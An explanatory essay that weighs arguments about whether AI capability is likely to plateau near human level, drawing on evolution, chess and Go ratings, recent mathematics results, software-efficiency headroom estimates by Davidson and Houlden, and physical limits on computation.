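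The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar point about biology in *Superintelligence*. He sees "no reason to suppose Homo sapiens to have reached the apex of cognitive effectiveness" that a biological system could attain. He thinks people are more like "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that they filled that niche because they got there first.

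In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) argues that there is no known reason why the difficulty of building intelligent systems should show "the specific irregularity of curving sharply upward just after accessing human equivalence".

Chalmers's claim is about the highest possible intelligence, Bostrom's is about the best possible biological brain, and Yudkowsky's is about how hard the next step is. Yudkowsky could be wrong while Chalmers is right, if much smarter systems are possible but very hard to build.

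### The argument as a probability

Suppose the best possible system lies somewhere between human level and 10 billion times human level, measured, for example, by the effective compute that an AI system of today's design would need to match it. That range covers ten orders of magnitude. If the ceiling is equally likely to fall in each of them, there is a 10 percent chance that it lies within a factor of ten of human level and a 3 percent chance that it lies within a factor of two.

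This result depends on the width of the range. If the range spans three orders of magnitude, the chance that the ceiling falls in the first one is 33 percent, compared with 3 percent if it spans 30. Someone who already believes there is little headroom will not find a nearby ceiling surprising.

The result depends even more on the scale. The table uses the same range and again gives the probability that the ceiling lies within a factor of ten of human level. Each row spreads the probability evenly over a different scale.

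| Scale on which every position is equally likely | Chance of a ceiling within a factor of ten |
|---|---|
| The measure itself, from 1 to 10 billion | About 1 in a billion |
| Orders of magnitude, from 0 to 10 | 10% |
| Logarithm of one plus the number of orders of magnitude | 29% |
| Share of human mistakes eliminated, if each order of magnitude eliminates 90% of those that remain | 90% |

Probability spread evenly over one scale can be very uneven on another, so the calculation can't show by itself that a low ceiling is unlikely. But some scales are more reasonable than others. Spreading probability evenly over the first scale puts 90 percent of it in the highest order of magnitude, which nobody has a reason to believe.

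The last scale has the opposite fault. Someone applying it to mice would have been 90 percent sure that the ceiling lay within a factor of ten of mouse level, and would later have made the same mistake about monkeys and apes. If people are, say, three orders of magnitude above mice, the chance of evolution getting that far was 1 in 1,000 on this scale. If the ceiling had instead been equally likely to fall in any of the 13 orders of magnitude above mice, the chance would have been 10 in 13.

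That favours counting orders of magnitude equally, though less strongly than it appears to. Only a species that has evolved enough intelligence can ask the question, so people would find that evolution had passed the earlier levels whatever the odds were. Yudkowsky raises the same problem with using Earth's history to judge how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

Using a measure such as Elo points gives the same 10 percent if each tenfold increase in compute adds an equal number of points, but it changes the meaning of "just above". If each tenfold increase added only 10 IQ points, a ceiling three tenfold increases away would put the best possible system 30 points above the best human.

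The calculation also assumes that the third premise is true, but there could be a link between the ceiling and human level that nobody knows of. Someone who sees a 20 percent chance of a link that puts the ceiling close to human level should put the probability of a nearby ceiling at 28 percent, which is 20 percent plus a tenth of the remaining 80 percent. Most objections to the argument propose such a link.

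### Learning from people

The first premise is true of the highest possible ceiling, but a system can level off much earlier because of the data it learns from. Training data is the clearest candidate for a link between a ceiling and human level. Language models begin by learning to predict text, most of which people wrote. A perfect predictor of human writing would write as people do, mistakes included, so these models might level off near human level.

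A model that learns from people's answers could still do better than any one of them. Suppose 101 people answer a difficult yes-or-no question, each is right 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right 98 percent of the time, so a model that learned to give the most common answer would be right more often than any of them. But the model would also learn any misconception the people share.

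Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. An astronomer can report a star's brightness by copying a number from an instrument, but a model would need information about the star to predict that number. It is uncertain how much of this information a model acquires in ordinary training.

The best reply is that AI systems can learn from something other than people. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself and went far past human level. A game of Go always has a clear winner, but much of science, business and politics has no such check. When people judge the answers instead, a system learns to produce what they rate highly. The system can still surpass its judges, since people often recognise good ideas they couldn't have had, but only as long as they can tell better answers from worse ones.

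Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. They think that getting from AGI to superintelligence will probably require data that people did not produce. Today's systems can get worse if they train on text from other models. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether more capable systems could generate better data through simulations, search and interactive environments.

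The objection therefore holds for systems that only imitate people. For them, a ceiling near human level would be no coincidence, but it would limit only that training method, and developers could get past it by finding another.

### What stopped evolution

The second premise is that biological limits held human intelligence down. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, an online essay, describes the human level as an accident of evolution, set by such limits as how slowly nerve cells fire and how large a skull fits through the birth canal. Nerve fibres carry signals at no more than 75 metres per second, and a machine can send them about four million times as fast. Nerve cells can fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most about a hundred sequential steps.

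*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog essay on evolved brains, adds that the cells of the human cortex are already close to the smallest workable size. Smaller cells would help by shortening the distance signals travel, but much smaller ones would misfire because channels in their membranes open at random.

Nobody knows which limit on human brain size mattered most. Yudkowsky is unsure how much the birth canal mattered, since some people have unusually large heads without harm to their mothers, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. He concludes that recent evolution probably did not select strongly for larger brains.

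Alternatively, evolution may have stopped increasing intelligence at the point where more of it was no longer useful, in which case more might not be useful to machines either.

But evolution favors greater intelligence only if it leads to more surviving descendants. Yudkowsky mentions the mathematician John von Neumann, whom many considered the cleverest person of his time. Von Neumann had one child, and although his ideas were very valuable to other people, that did little to spread his genes. A company that runs AI researchers, by contrast, earns money from their ideas.

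There is also evidence that the benefits of extra intelligence outweighed its energy use for most of human evolution. The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allows it to do the same thinking with 19 percent. If more thinking were worth little, evolution would favour a smaller brain, leaving the saved energy for the rest of the body. Instead, over about five million years, the brain grew to roughly four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that better brain algorithms made additional thinking more valuable, though he accepts that its value for survival may have levelled off since.

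In his *Philosophy Now* article *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, James Miles argues that evolution stopped for a different reason. Once language and culture allowed people to live in groups of thousands, he writes, natural selection no longer had anything to act on. He concludes that minds much cleverer than ours will never evolve anywhere.

The claim that selection stopped is doubtful. Yudkowsky mentions molecular evidence that human genetic change may have sped up a hundredfold since the beginning of agriculture, though much of that change may concern digestion and skin colour. Even if Miles is right, his conclusion covers only minds that evolve naturally. His conclusion also fits Bostrom's view. If evolution stops raising intelligence as soon as a species can start a civilisation, people are close to the minimum intelligence a civilisation needs, which is a poor guide to how intelligent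 a mind can be.

Evolution is also slow, and the designs it can reach are limited. In a population of 500,000, a mutation that raises reproductive success by 3 percent has about a 6 percent chance of spreading to everyone. If it does, it takes about 875 generations, or more than 20,000 years in humans. Evolution rarely reaches designs that have no useful intermediate forms. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel, which is very efficient but has evolved only a handful of times.

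Human intelligence might therefore be a peak that small changes can't improve on, even though much higher peaks exist. Chalmers thinks AI is unlikely to get stuck this way. Intelligence can vary in so many ways that some path upwards probably remains, and a designer who sees a better design some distance away can leap to it.

But some of the brain's limits may have been useful. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by N. Lawrence that people had to develop deep, abstract models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine with fast connections might not need such abstractions, and so might never form them. Genewein and colleagues answer that models seem to learn many human abstractions from human data, but are not sure that this is enough. If Lawrence is right, removing the limits on human brains would not by itself produce a better mind.

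### Whether human thought is already universal

The physicist David Deutsch argues that people can, in principle, understand anything that any mind can understand. A machine could then surpass them only in speed and memory, and people can add to both by using computers. If he is right, a ceiling on understanding at human level would not be a coincidence, because people could already understand everything that any mind can.

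Similarly, in the theory of computation, even a very simple computer can run any program a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory. Yudkowsky discusses a fictional version for minds, the "General Intelligence Theorem" in Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, according to which a mind that reaches human level can think about anything thinkable.

Yudkowsky replies with the example of people who can't learn linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. With unlimited time and paper, such a person could simulate von Neumann's brain by hand. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person simulating him still would not. An immortal mouse would also count as universal by this standard.

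The reply refutes the argument from computation, but Deutsch's claim is about understanding. Someone who shares his view could say that anyone would learn linear algebra with enough time, interest and good teaching. Yudkowsky thinks some people probably never could. Neither side can test its claim, because nobody has unlimited time.

The claim loses most of its practical importance when time is limited. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who doubts that AI will become superhuman in general, points out in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that no real computer has infinite time or memory. Bostrom writes that a simulated brain running 10,000 times as fast as a biological one could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. No single person could work out an idea that takes 200 years of thought, but a mind this fast would need about a week.

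Yudkowsky concedes that people seem able to grasp every future technology they can imagine. That is weak evidence for universality, because people are unlikely to imagine a technology they can't grasp.

### Trade-offs between abilities

Kelly also asks the central question in this dispute, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" He reasons that temperature, space and speed all have limits, so reason probably does too. But a limit can be far above human ability. The fastest sprinters reach about 12 metres per second, and light travels 25 million times as fast.

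Kelly's better argument is that an engineer can't optimise everything at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. In an essay on The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel applies the "no free lunch" theorems to minds. He compares a superintelligence to an organism fitter than every living species in that species' own environment. Such an organism would have to tolerate heat better than the bacteria at deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas, so Hoel concludes that it can't exist.

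An AI system could surpass people at everything they do without being the best possible at any of it. Trade-offs force a system to lose some of one ability to gain more of another only when it has used up its resources. If memory and creativity compete for the same brain tissue, a system with ten times as much of the equivalent resource can have more of both. A reader of Hoel's essay pointed out that people outdo lizards at a huge variety of problems, and that people might themselves be far from the point where every gain requires a loss.

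*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* cites evidence from psychology that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, which is hard to explain if abilities mostly come at each other's expense. A machine could also switch between ways of thinking to suit the task, whereas a person can't temporarily weaken their memory to become more creative.

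Hoel has since acknowledged that single AI systems now do well at many tasks. He expects general AI at human level within his lifetime but still considers true superintelligence impossible. His principle gives no reason for the limit to lie between those two levels.

### Limits in practice

Other sceptics expect a low limit in practice, whatever physics allows. The AI researcher François Chollet argues that a brain is only one part of an intelligent system, along with a body, other people, tools and accumulated knowledge, so improving the brain alone soon brings little gain. Morning Coffee's blog post *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) includes his argument among those for a plateau, but considers it human-centred to count on a plateau.

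Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscientist and computer entrepreneur, stresses that a machine has to learn how the world works, and that the experiments and practice this requires take time however fast the machine thinks. Kelly agrees that thinking alone can't solve problems such as ageing. He writes that physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that nobody can speed up the metabolism of a cell.

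The benefit of faster thinking varies between fields. Yudkowsky observes that astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments, so faster thinking would help them little. But most laboratories close at night because the researchers have to sleep. He takes this as a sign that thinking time, not equipment, limits those laboratories.

Chollet, Hawkins and Kelly give good reasons to expect that intelligence alone won't achieve everything, but they don't show why its usefulness would run out just above human level. People face the same shortage of instruments and experiments.

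### Chimpanzees, ordinary people and geniuses

Some arguments that intelligence could go far beyond human level start from how similar brains are. The human brain has much the same anatomy as a chimpanzee's, yet people have landed on the moon. Bostrom writes that the minds of a dull and a clever person are nearly indistinguishable from a less human-centred perspective. If such small differences matter so much, a machine that differed a little more from people might be far more capable than they are.

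The comparison with chimpanzees is weaker than it looks, because much of the gap may come from one threshold that a species crosses only once, the ability to accumulate knowledge. People can talk and write, so their knowledge builds up over generations, and there are far more people than chimpanzees. An AI system that already learns from everything people have written might not make a second leap of that size.

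Yudkowsky finds it hard to believe that a species as young as ours has already crossed every important threshold. He doubts that language was the last one, because the printing press brought gains that seem larger than those from speech or writing. People also share knowledge inefficiently. A teacher needs years to pass on a skill, while a developer can copy an AI system along with everything it has learned.

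The history of human evolution counts against a steep rise in difficulty between apes and people. Evolution covered the distance in about five million years with a fourfold increase in brain size, and Yudkowsky sees no sign that each improvement took longer than the last. He would be astonished if engineers found the final stretch to human level as hard as everything before it. However, this evidence concerns progress up to human level and bears only indirectly on progress beyond it.

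The comparison between ordinary and outstanding people has a different flaw. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Katja Grace (2015) imagines a yard full of rocket cars, some of which can barely crawl because a part is broken. Someone who builds a first car from scratch that crawls at the same speed is not close to building a rocket car, because designing one took two centuries, while repairing a broken one takes an afternoon.

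Less able people may likewise have faulty copies of the same brain design. If much of the variation in intelligence comes from harmful mutations, people would differ widely in ability even if the design were very hard to improve. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, and that AI surpassed the abilities of the dead long ago but did not then quickly reach those of the living.

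Grace questions the prediction that AI will move quickly through the human range, which is a claim about speed. In the comments, Grace agrees that AI far beyond human abilities is likely but doesn't see how the similarity of human brains supports this. The mutation theory weakens one argument for headroom, because if geniuses are people with unusually few faults, they may be close to the best the human design can do.

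A passage on Econlib, an economics website, gives a reason to think that even the human design has room for more intelligence. Many gene variants affect intelligence, and nobody has all the helpful ones. Suppose there are 1,000 equally important helpful variants, and each person has an even chance of having each one. The average person would have 500, and only about one person in a billion would have more than 595, far short of 1,000.

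The effects would surely stop adding up long before that, and some of the variants may be harmful in other ways. But if the effects still added up at 650 variants, a person with that many would be much more intelligent than anyone alive. This is a better argument from human variation than comparing dull and clever people, because it is about whether the same changes could continue past the top of the human range.

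### Stalling without a ceiling

Even if the ceiling is far above human level, AI may approach it slowly or never reach it. Chalmers distinguishes the possibility that people are near an upper limit from the possibility that each improvement leads to a smaller one. The coincidence argument applies only to the first, and he considers the second, diminishing returns, perhaps the more serious obstacle.

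Suppose a system at human level designs one that is 10 percent more intelligent, which designs one that is 5 percent more intelligent again, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Intelligence would keep rising but never get more than about 21 percent above human level, even if physics allows a mind a billion times as capable. Levelling off there would not be a coincidence, because the process started at human level and its gains shrank quickly. More compute or a new method could speed it up again.

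## Evidence on how much room there is above human level

The coincidence argument is a reason to doubt that a ceiling lies just above human level, but it doesn't show what happens once machines reach that level. Games provide the best evidence, because programs passed the best human players years ago and every game has a clear result.

### Chess and Go

Chess programs kept improving after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Stockfish's developers rate version 14, from 2021, at least 400 Elo points above version 7, a top program in 2016, which is a gain of about 80 points a year.

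CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3,792 in May. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Taken at face value, the 910-point gap implies odds of almost 200 to 1 in the program's favor.

The true margin over human players is uncertain because ratings compare players only within one pool, and top programs now play each other, not people. Pohl (2026), who also tests programs, says that they no longer have realistic human ratings, and uses the name "Celo" (computer Elo) instead. A program's rating also depends on the list. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 4,093 in one variant of chess and 3,829 in another.

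Progress in rating points has slowed but not stopped. The table shows how much recent versions of Stockfish gained over their predecessors. A game pair is two games from the same opening, with the programs swapping sides.

| Version | Elo gain | Game pairs won for each one lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | up to 50 | up to 12 |
| Stockfish 17 | up to 46 | up to 4.5 |
| Stockfish 18 | up to 46 | 4 |
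| Stockfish 19 | up to 44 | more than 3 |

The last three versions added at most 136 points in a little over three years, about half the earlier yearly pace. One explanation is that the programs are getting close to perfect play. When neither side makes many mistakes, most games end in a draw, and a better program has few chances to win. Progress in speed looks better. According to Stockfish's developers, version 17 can analyse games at least six times as fast as version 14 at roughly the same quality. The two versions came out about three years apart, so efficiency improved by around 75 percent a year.

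If chess has a ceiling that programs are now approaching, it is far above the level of the best human players. Go programs improved past human level faster than chess programs did. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in 2016. The next year, the self-taught AlphaGo Zero beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none.

### A game with almost no room above people

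Checkers had little room above the best human play. Marion Tinsley, the strongest human player, lost fewer than ten games in more than 40 years. In 2007, a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer proved that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Even a perfect program could therefore have beaten Tinsley only in the rare games where he made one.

Checkers leaves so little room above the best human players because it is a fairly small game, with about 5 × 10^20 possible positions compared with roughly 10^44 in chess, and because a player can make small errors and still draw. This is weak evidence about intelligence in general, but it suggests that the room above human level on a given task depends on how many serious mistakes the best people still make. The best chess players turned out to make many, although nobody could have known how many before programs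 began to exploit them.

### Mathematics and algorithms

AI systems recently surpassed people on some of the hardest problems in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which is about how little room it takes to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

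The same month, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Anthropic's model found the core of its algorithm without human input. Computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, so experts had believed in a limit on algorithms that did not exist. The result concerns very large problems and doesn't necessarily make programs faster in practice.

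These results don't show how far above people the models are, because mathematics has no equivalent of a chess rating. Researchers posted simpler refutations of the hypothesis within days, so they could understand the idea and improve on it once they had seen it. Some of the models' advantage comes from the amount of work they can do, such as the century of combined work that OpenAI's agents put into the Navier–Stokes problem.

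In mathematics, as in games, a computer can check the answer, because a program such as Lean can verify every step of a proof. Models can therefore learn from their own attempts. Chan and colleagues note that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for systems better than themselves, so this feedback matters more as models improve.

Other fields can't supply feedback as quickly. Suppose a model needs a million graded attempts to master a skill. If a computer grades one attempt per second, that takes 12 days. If each attempt is a two-week laboratory experiment, 1,000 laboratories running one experiment at a time without a break would need 38 years. Chan and colleagues cite biology as a field where progress may depend on slower, noisier or costlier feedback. They think AI research is better placed, since agents can change a training method, run it and see whether it helped.

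The record of machines surpassing humans is a biased sample, because where people can easily measure whether a machine has passed them, developers can usually train it on the same measure. Chess, Go and mathematics are good evidence that progress does not naturally stop at human level when feedback is plentiful, but they are weak evidence about areas such as political judgement, where a system might level off near human level without anyone being able to tell.

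### Estimating the headroom in software

Davidson and Houlden estimate that software improvements could raise training efficiency by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI systems take over all AI research. This is the headroom that matters most for a software intelligence explosion.

Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first system able to automate AI research will take 10^28 operations, whereas a person's learning up to about age 30 takes roughly 10^24. People would then learn about 10,000 times as efficiently as the system. Both figures are uncertain, so Davidson and Houlden allow for a gap of 100 to 1 million times. Closing a 10,000-fold gap would make the system like a person with 10,000 lifetimes in which to learn.

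They then list ways in which learning could become more efficient than it is in the brain:

| Possible improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of a given size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| No biological constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best features of different people's brains | 3 to 10 times |
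| A better basic learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Copies that share what they know directly | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low ends gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden lower the high end to 10 because 14 seems extreme and some gains may overlap. Adding the gap between the system and the brain gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

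Only the first row is based on even a rough calculation. By a rule of thumb for language models, a model should train on about 20 words or word pieces per parameter, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections between nerve cells, which play a similar role, but it takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, counting one per second. That is about one two-millionth of the data it should get under the rule. If so, a smaller network with more data could match the brain using 10,000 to 100,000 times less compute. But the rule describes one kind of artificial network, and the best balance between size and data may be completely different for a brain.

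The other rows are mostly guesses. Davidson and Houlden write that it is hard to know how much AI would gain from a better learning algorithm or from being free of biological constraints, and they call the distance to the ceiling a "massive remaining uncertainty". Critics ask why better teaching material should bring at most a 300-fold gain rather than a 3,000-fold or 3-million-fold one, since known physical limits hardly constrain the answer. Davidson has conceded that the true range is wider than the model's and that some of the figures are guesses from people with relevant expertise.

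There is also reason to think the estimate is too high. The largest efficiency gain that Davidson and Houlden could find in Epoch AI's data was about 2 orders of magnitude in three years, for models at the level of GPT-2. But that figure measures the reduction in compute needed to match an old model. Such reductions must run out sooner than gains in what a large training run can achieve, because any given level of ability requires some minimum amount of compute.

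The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects more specifically that part of software progress consists of optimisations for a particular set of chips and size of model. The gains from each are limited, and developers keep finding more only because the chips and models keep changing. If the chips stayed fixed, this source of progress could run out long before software reached any fundamental limit.

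Another forum post, *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, predicts that limits will take hold once AI reaches roughly the human level of knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". Its first argument is that Moore's Law is slowing. But slower improvement in chips doesn't explain why better software, or more chips of the same kind, would stop helping at human level.

Other estimates of software headroom are similar but not independent. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also think that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people and that the upper bound is far beyond the brain. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates about 12 orders of magnitude of headroom, but takes the part above the brain from Davidson and Houlden.

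### What the headroom would buy

Davidson and colleagues note that a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute has recently yielded about one generation of progress, such as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If that relationship continues, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of headroom would allow two to five more such steps.

Davidson and Houlden illustrate a million-fold increase with an example based on an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt. A company that starts with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, might end up with 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast. Each would exceed a top human expert in ability by about three times the gap between a top expert and a median one.

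Davidson and Houlden also convert headroom into years of progress. They count each order of magnitude as one year because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. The conversion depends on the rate of software improvement, and estimates of that rate vary widely. If software improves sixfold a year and training compute grows about fourfold, effective compute grows about 25-fold a year, and the same headroom equals only 4 to 11 years of progress.

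### A forecast of the speed

Davidson and Houlden combine the headroom with three other guesses, drawing values at random from a range for each. Full automation makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast at first, with a median of 8. The returns to research effort, r, start between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The third guess is how much progress speeds up when the number of AI researchers doubles. The number of chips stays fixed. The table shows how often the simulations produced a given number of years of progress, at the 2020–2024 pace, within a short time.

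| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They round the first column to about 60 and 20 percent and warn against trusting the exact numbers. Thirty years of progress in one year would require either 30 orders of magnitude of headroom or a fundamentally new approach to AI.

The feedback loop contributes less to these results than it seems to. Software accounts for half of recent progress in the model, so three years of overall progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. Under Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, the initial speed-up alone is at least that large 60 percent of the time. Ten years of progress in one year requires software to improve 20 times as fast, and the initial speed-up is at least that large 17 percent of the time. The forecast is almost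 the same as if the rate of progress jumped once and then stayed constant, because the simulations that accelerate and those that slow down roughly cancel out.

More room above human level mainly affects the chance of extreme outcomes. When Davidson raised the upper limit on gains beyond the brain from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude, the chance of at least three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of at least ten years of progress in one year rose by about 10 percentage points.

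Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a faster central estimate of about 6 orders of magnitude in the first year. By Davidson and Houlden's conversion, that equals six years of progress, which would use up all the headroom if the low end of their range is correct.

### Physical limits

Hardware also has room to improve. Forethought's estimate for chips starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At room temperature, one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit result erases at least 8 bits, or about 10 with the steps in between, so a joule could power about 3 × 10^19 such operations. Today's chips perform about 10^13 per joule, which leaves room for 6 orders of magnitude of improvement or slightly more. Current chip technology could achieve only about 2 of those.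 Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit.

If the brain performs 10^24 operations in 30 years, it performs about 10^15 a second on 20 watts, or 5 × 10^13 per joule. That is about five times as efficient as today's chips and nearly 6 orders of magnitude below the theoretical limit. The essay *Brain Efficiency* points out that forecasts should use the practical limit instead. Fast, reliable chips have to use more than the minimum energy on each bit, so the room above the brain is smaller than that.

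Companies could also make more chips. AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity. Forethought estimates that this share could rise 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now. Together, these increases would give more than 5 orders of magnitude of room for growth. Capturing all the Sun's energy from space would add another 9 orders of magnitude.

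| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 12 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 18 |
| More chips, powered from Earth | 5 | 23 |
| More chips, powered by the whole Sun | 9 | 32 |

The last row would add more minds rather than make one mind faster. The newsletter essay *Universal Limits on Intelligence* observes that the bigger a computer is, the more the speed of light slows it down. Light takes about eight minutes to travel from the Sun to the Earth, so messages between distant parts of a machine spread around the Sun would take minutes to arrive.

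In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated an upper limit on computing speed. Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy E to perform at most 4E/h operations a second, where h is Planck's constant. If a one-kilogram computer could use all the energy in its mass, about 9 × 10^16 joules, it could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. A one-kilowatt machine at today's efficiency performs about 10^16, which is 34 orders of magnitude fewer. Lloyd's computer would be more like a nuclear explosion than a machine anyone could build, so his limit shows only that computing power is finite.

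These distances may be much shorter when measured in ability than in computing power. If each tenfold increase in computing power added a hypothetical 10 IQ points, the 12 orders of magnitude for software would add 120 points, and all 23 available on Earth would add 230.

### How far acceleration lasts

Software progress accelerates only while r is above 1, so it could stop accelerating well before it reaches a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden estimate r at about 1.7 for software of the mid-2020s. They start from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and raise it to about 4, because better software also makes models more capable. They then lower it to about 1.7, because a fixed stock of chips would stop experiments and training runs from growing.

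If the ceiling is about 10 orders of magnitude away and r falls steadily from 1.7 to 0 by that point, r drops by 0.17 with each order of magnitude. It reaches 1 after (1.7 − 1) / 0.17, or about 4.1 orders of magnitude, when software is about 13,000 times as efficient as at the start.

The table works through this example, assuming that the first doubling takes a month and that doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up progress by 23 percent (Davidson and Houlden's median).

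| Improvement in software | r | Months since the start | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128-fold | 1.34 | 6 | 1.7 times |
| 16,000-fold | 0.98 | 9 | 2.1 times |
| 1-million-fold | 0.68 | 12 | 1.7 times |
| 17-million-fold | 0.47 | 15 | 0.9 times |
| 1-billion-fold | 0.16 | 33 | 0.07 times |

Progress peaks at only about twice its starting speed. After r falls below 1, software still improves another 1,000-fold in six months before progress becomes slower than it was at the start. The last factor of ten before the ceiling takes more than 20 years.

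Davidson and Houlden's forecast uses a median r of 1.2 because they expect r to have fallen that far by the time AI systems can do all the research. If r then kept falling by 0.17 with each order of magnitude of improvement, it would reach 1 after a 15-fold improvement and zero after about 7 orders of magnitude. That fits poorly with their median ceiling, which is 11 orders of magnitude beyond full automation.

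If r falls steadily to zero at the ceiling, progress accelerates over the first 1 − 1/r of the distance, where r is the starting value. The table shows this part of the distance in orders of magnitude.

| Distance to the ceiling | r starts at 1.2 | r starts at 1.7 | r starts at 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 orders of magnitude | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 11 orders of magnitude | 1.8 | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| 16 orders of magnitude | 2.7 | 6.6 | 11.6 |

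If r starts at 1.2, even the most distant ceiling allows less than 3 orders of magnitude of acceleration. Davidson and colleagues consider a similar case fairly plausible, in which software progress is rapid at first but slows after about 3 orders of magnitude. Further acceleration would then require better chips and more factories, so AI far beyond human ability would arrive only after long delays and a large industrial expansion.
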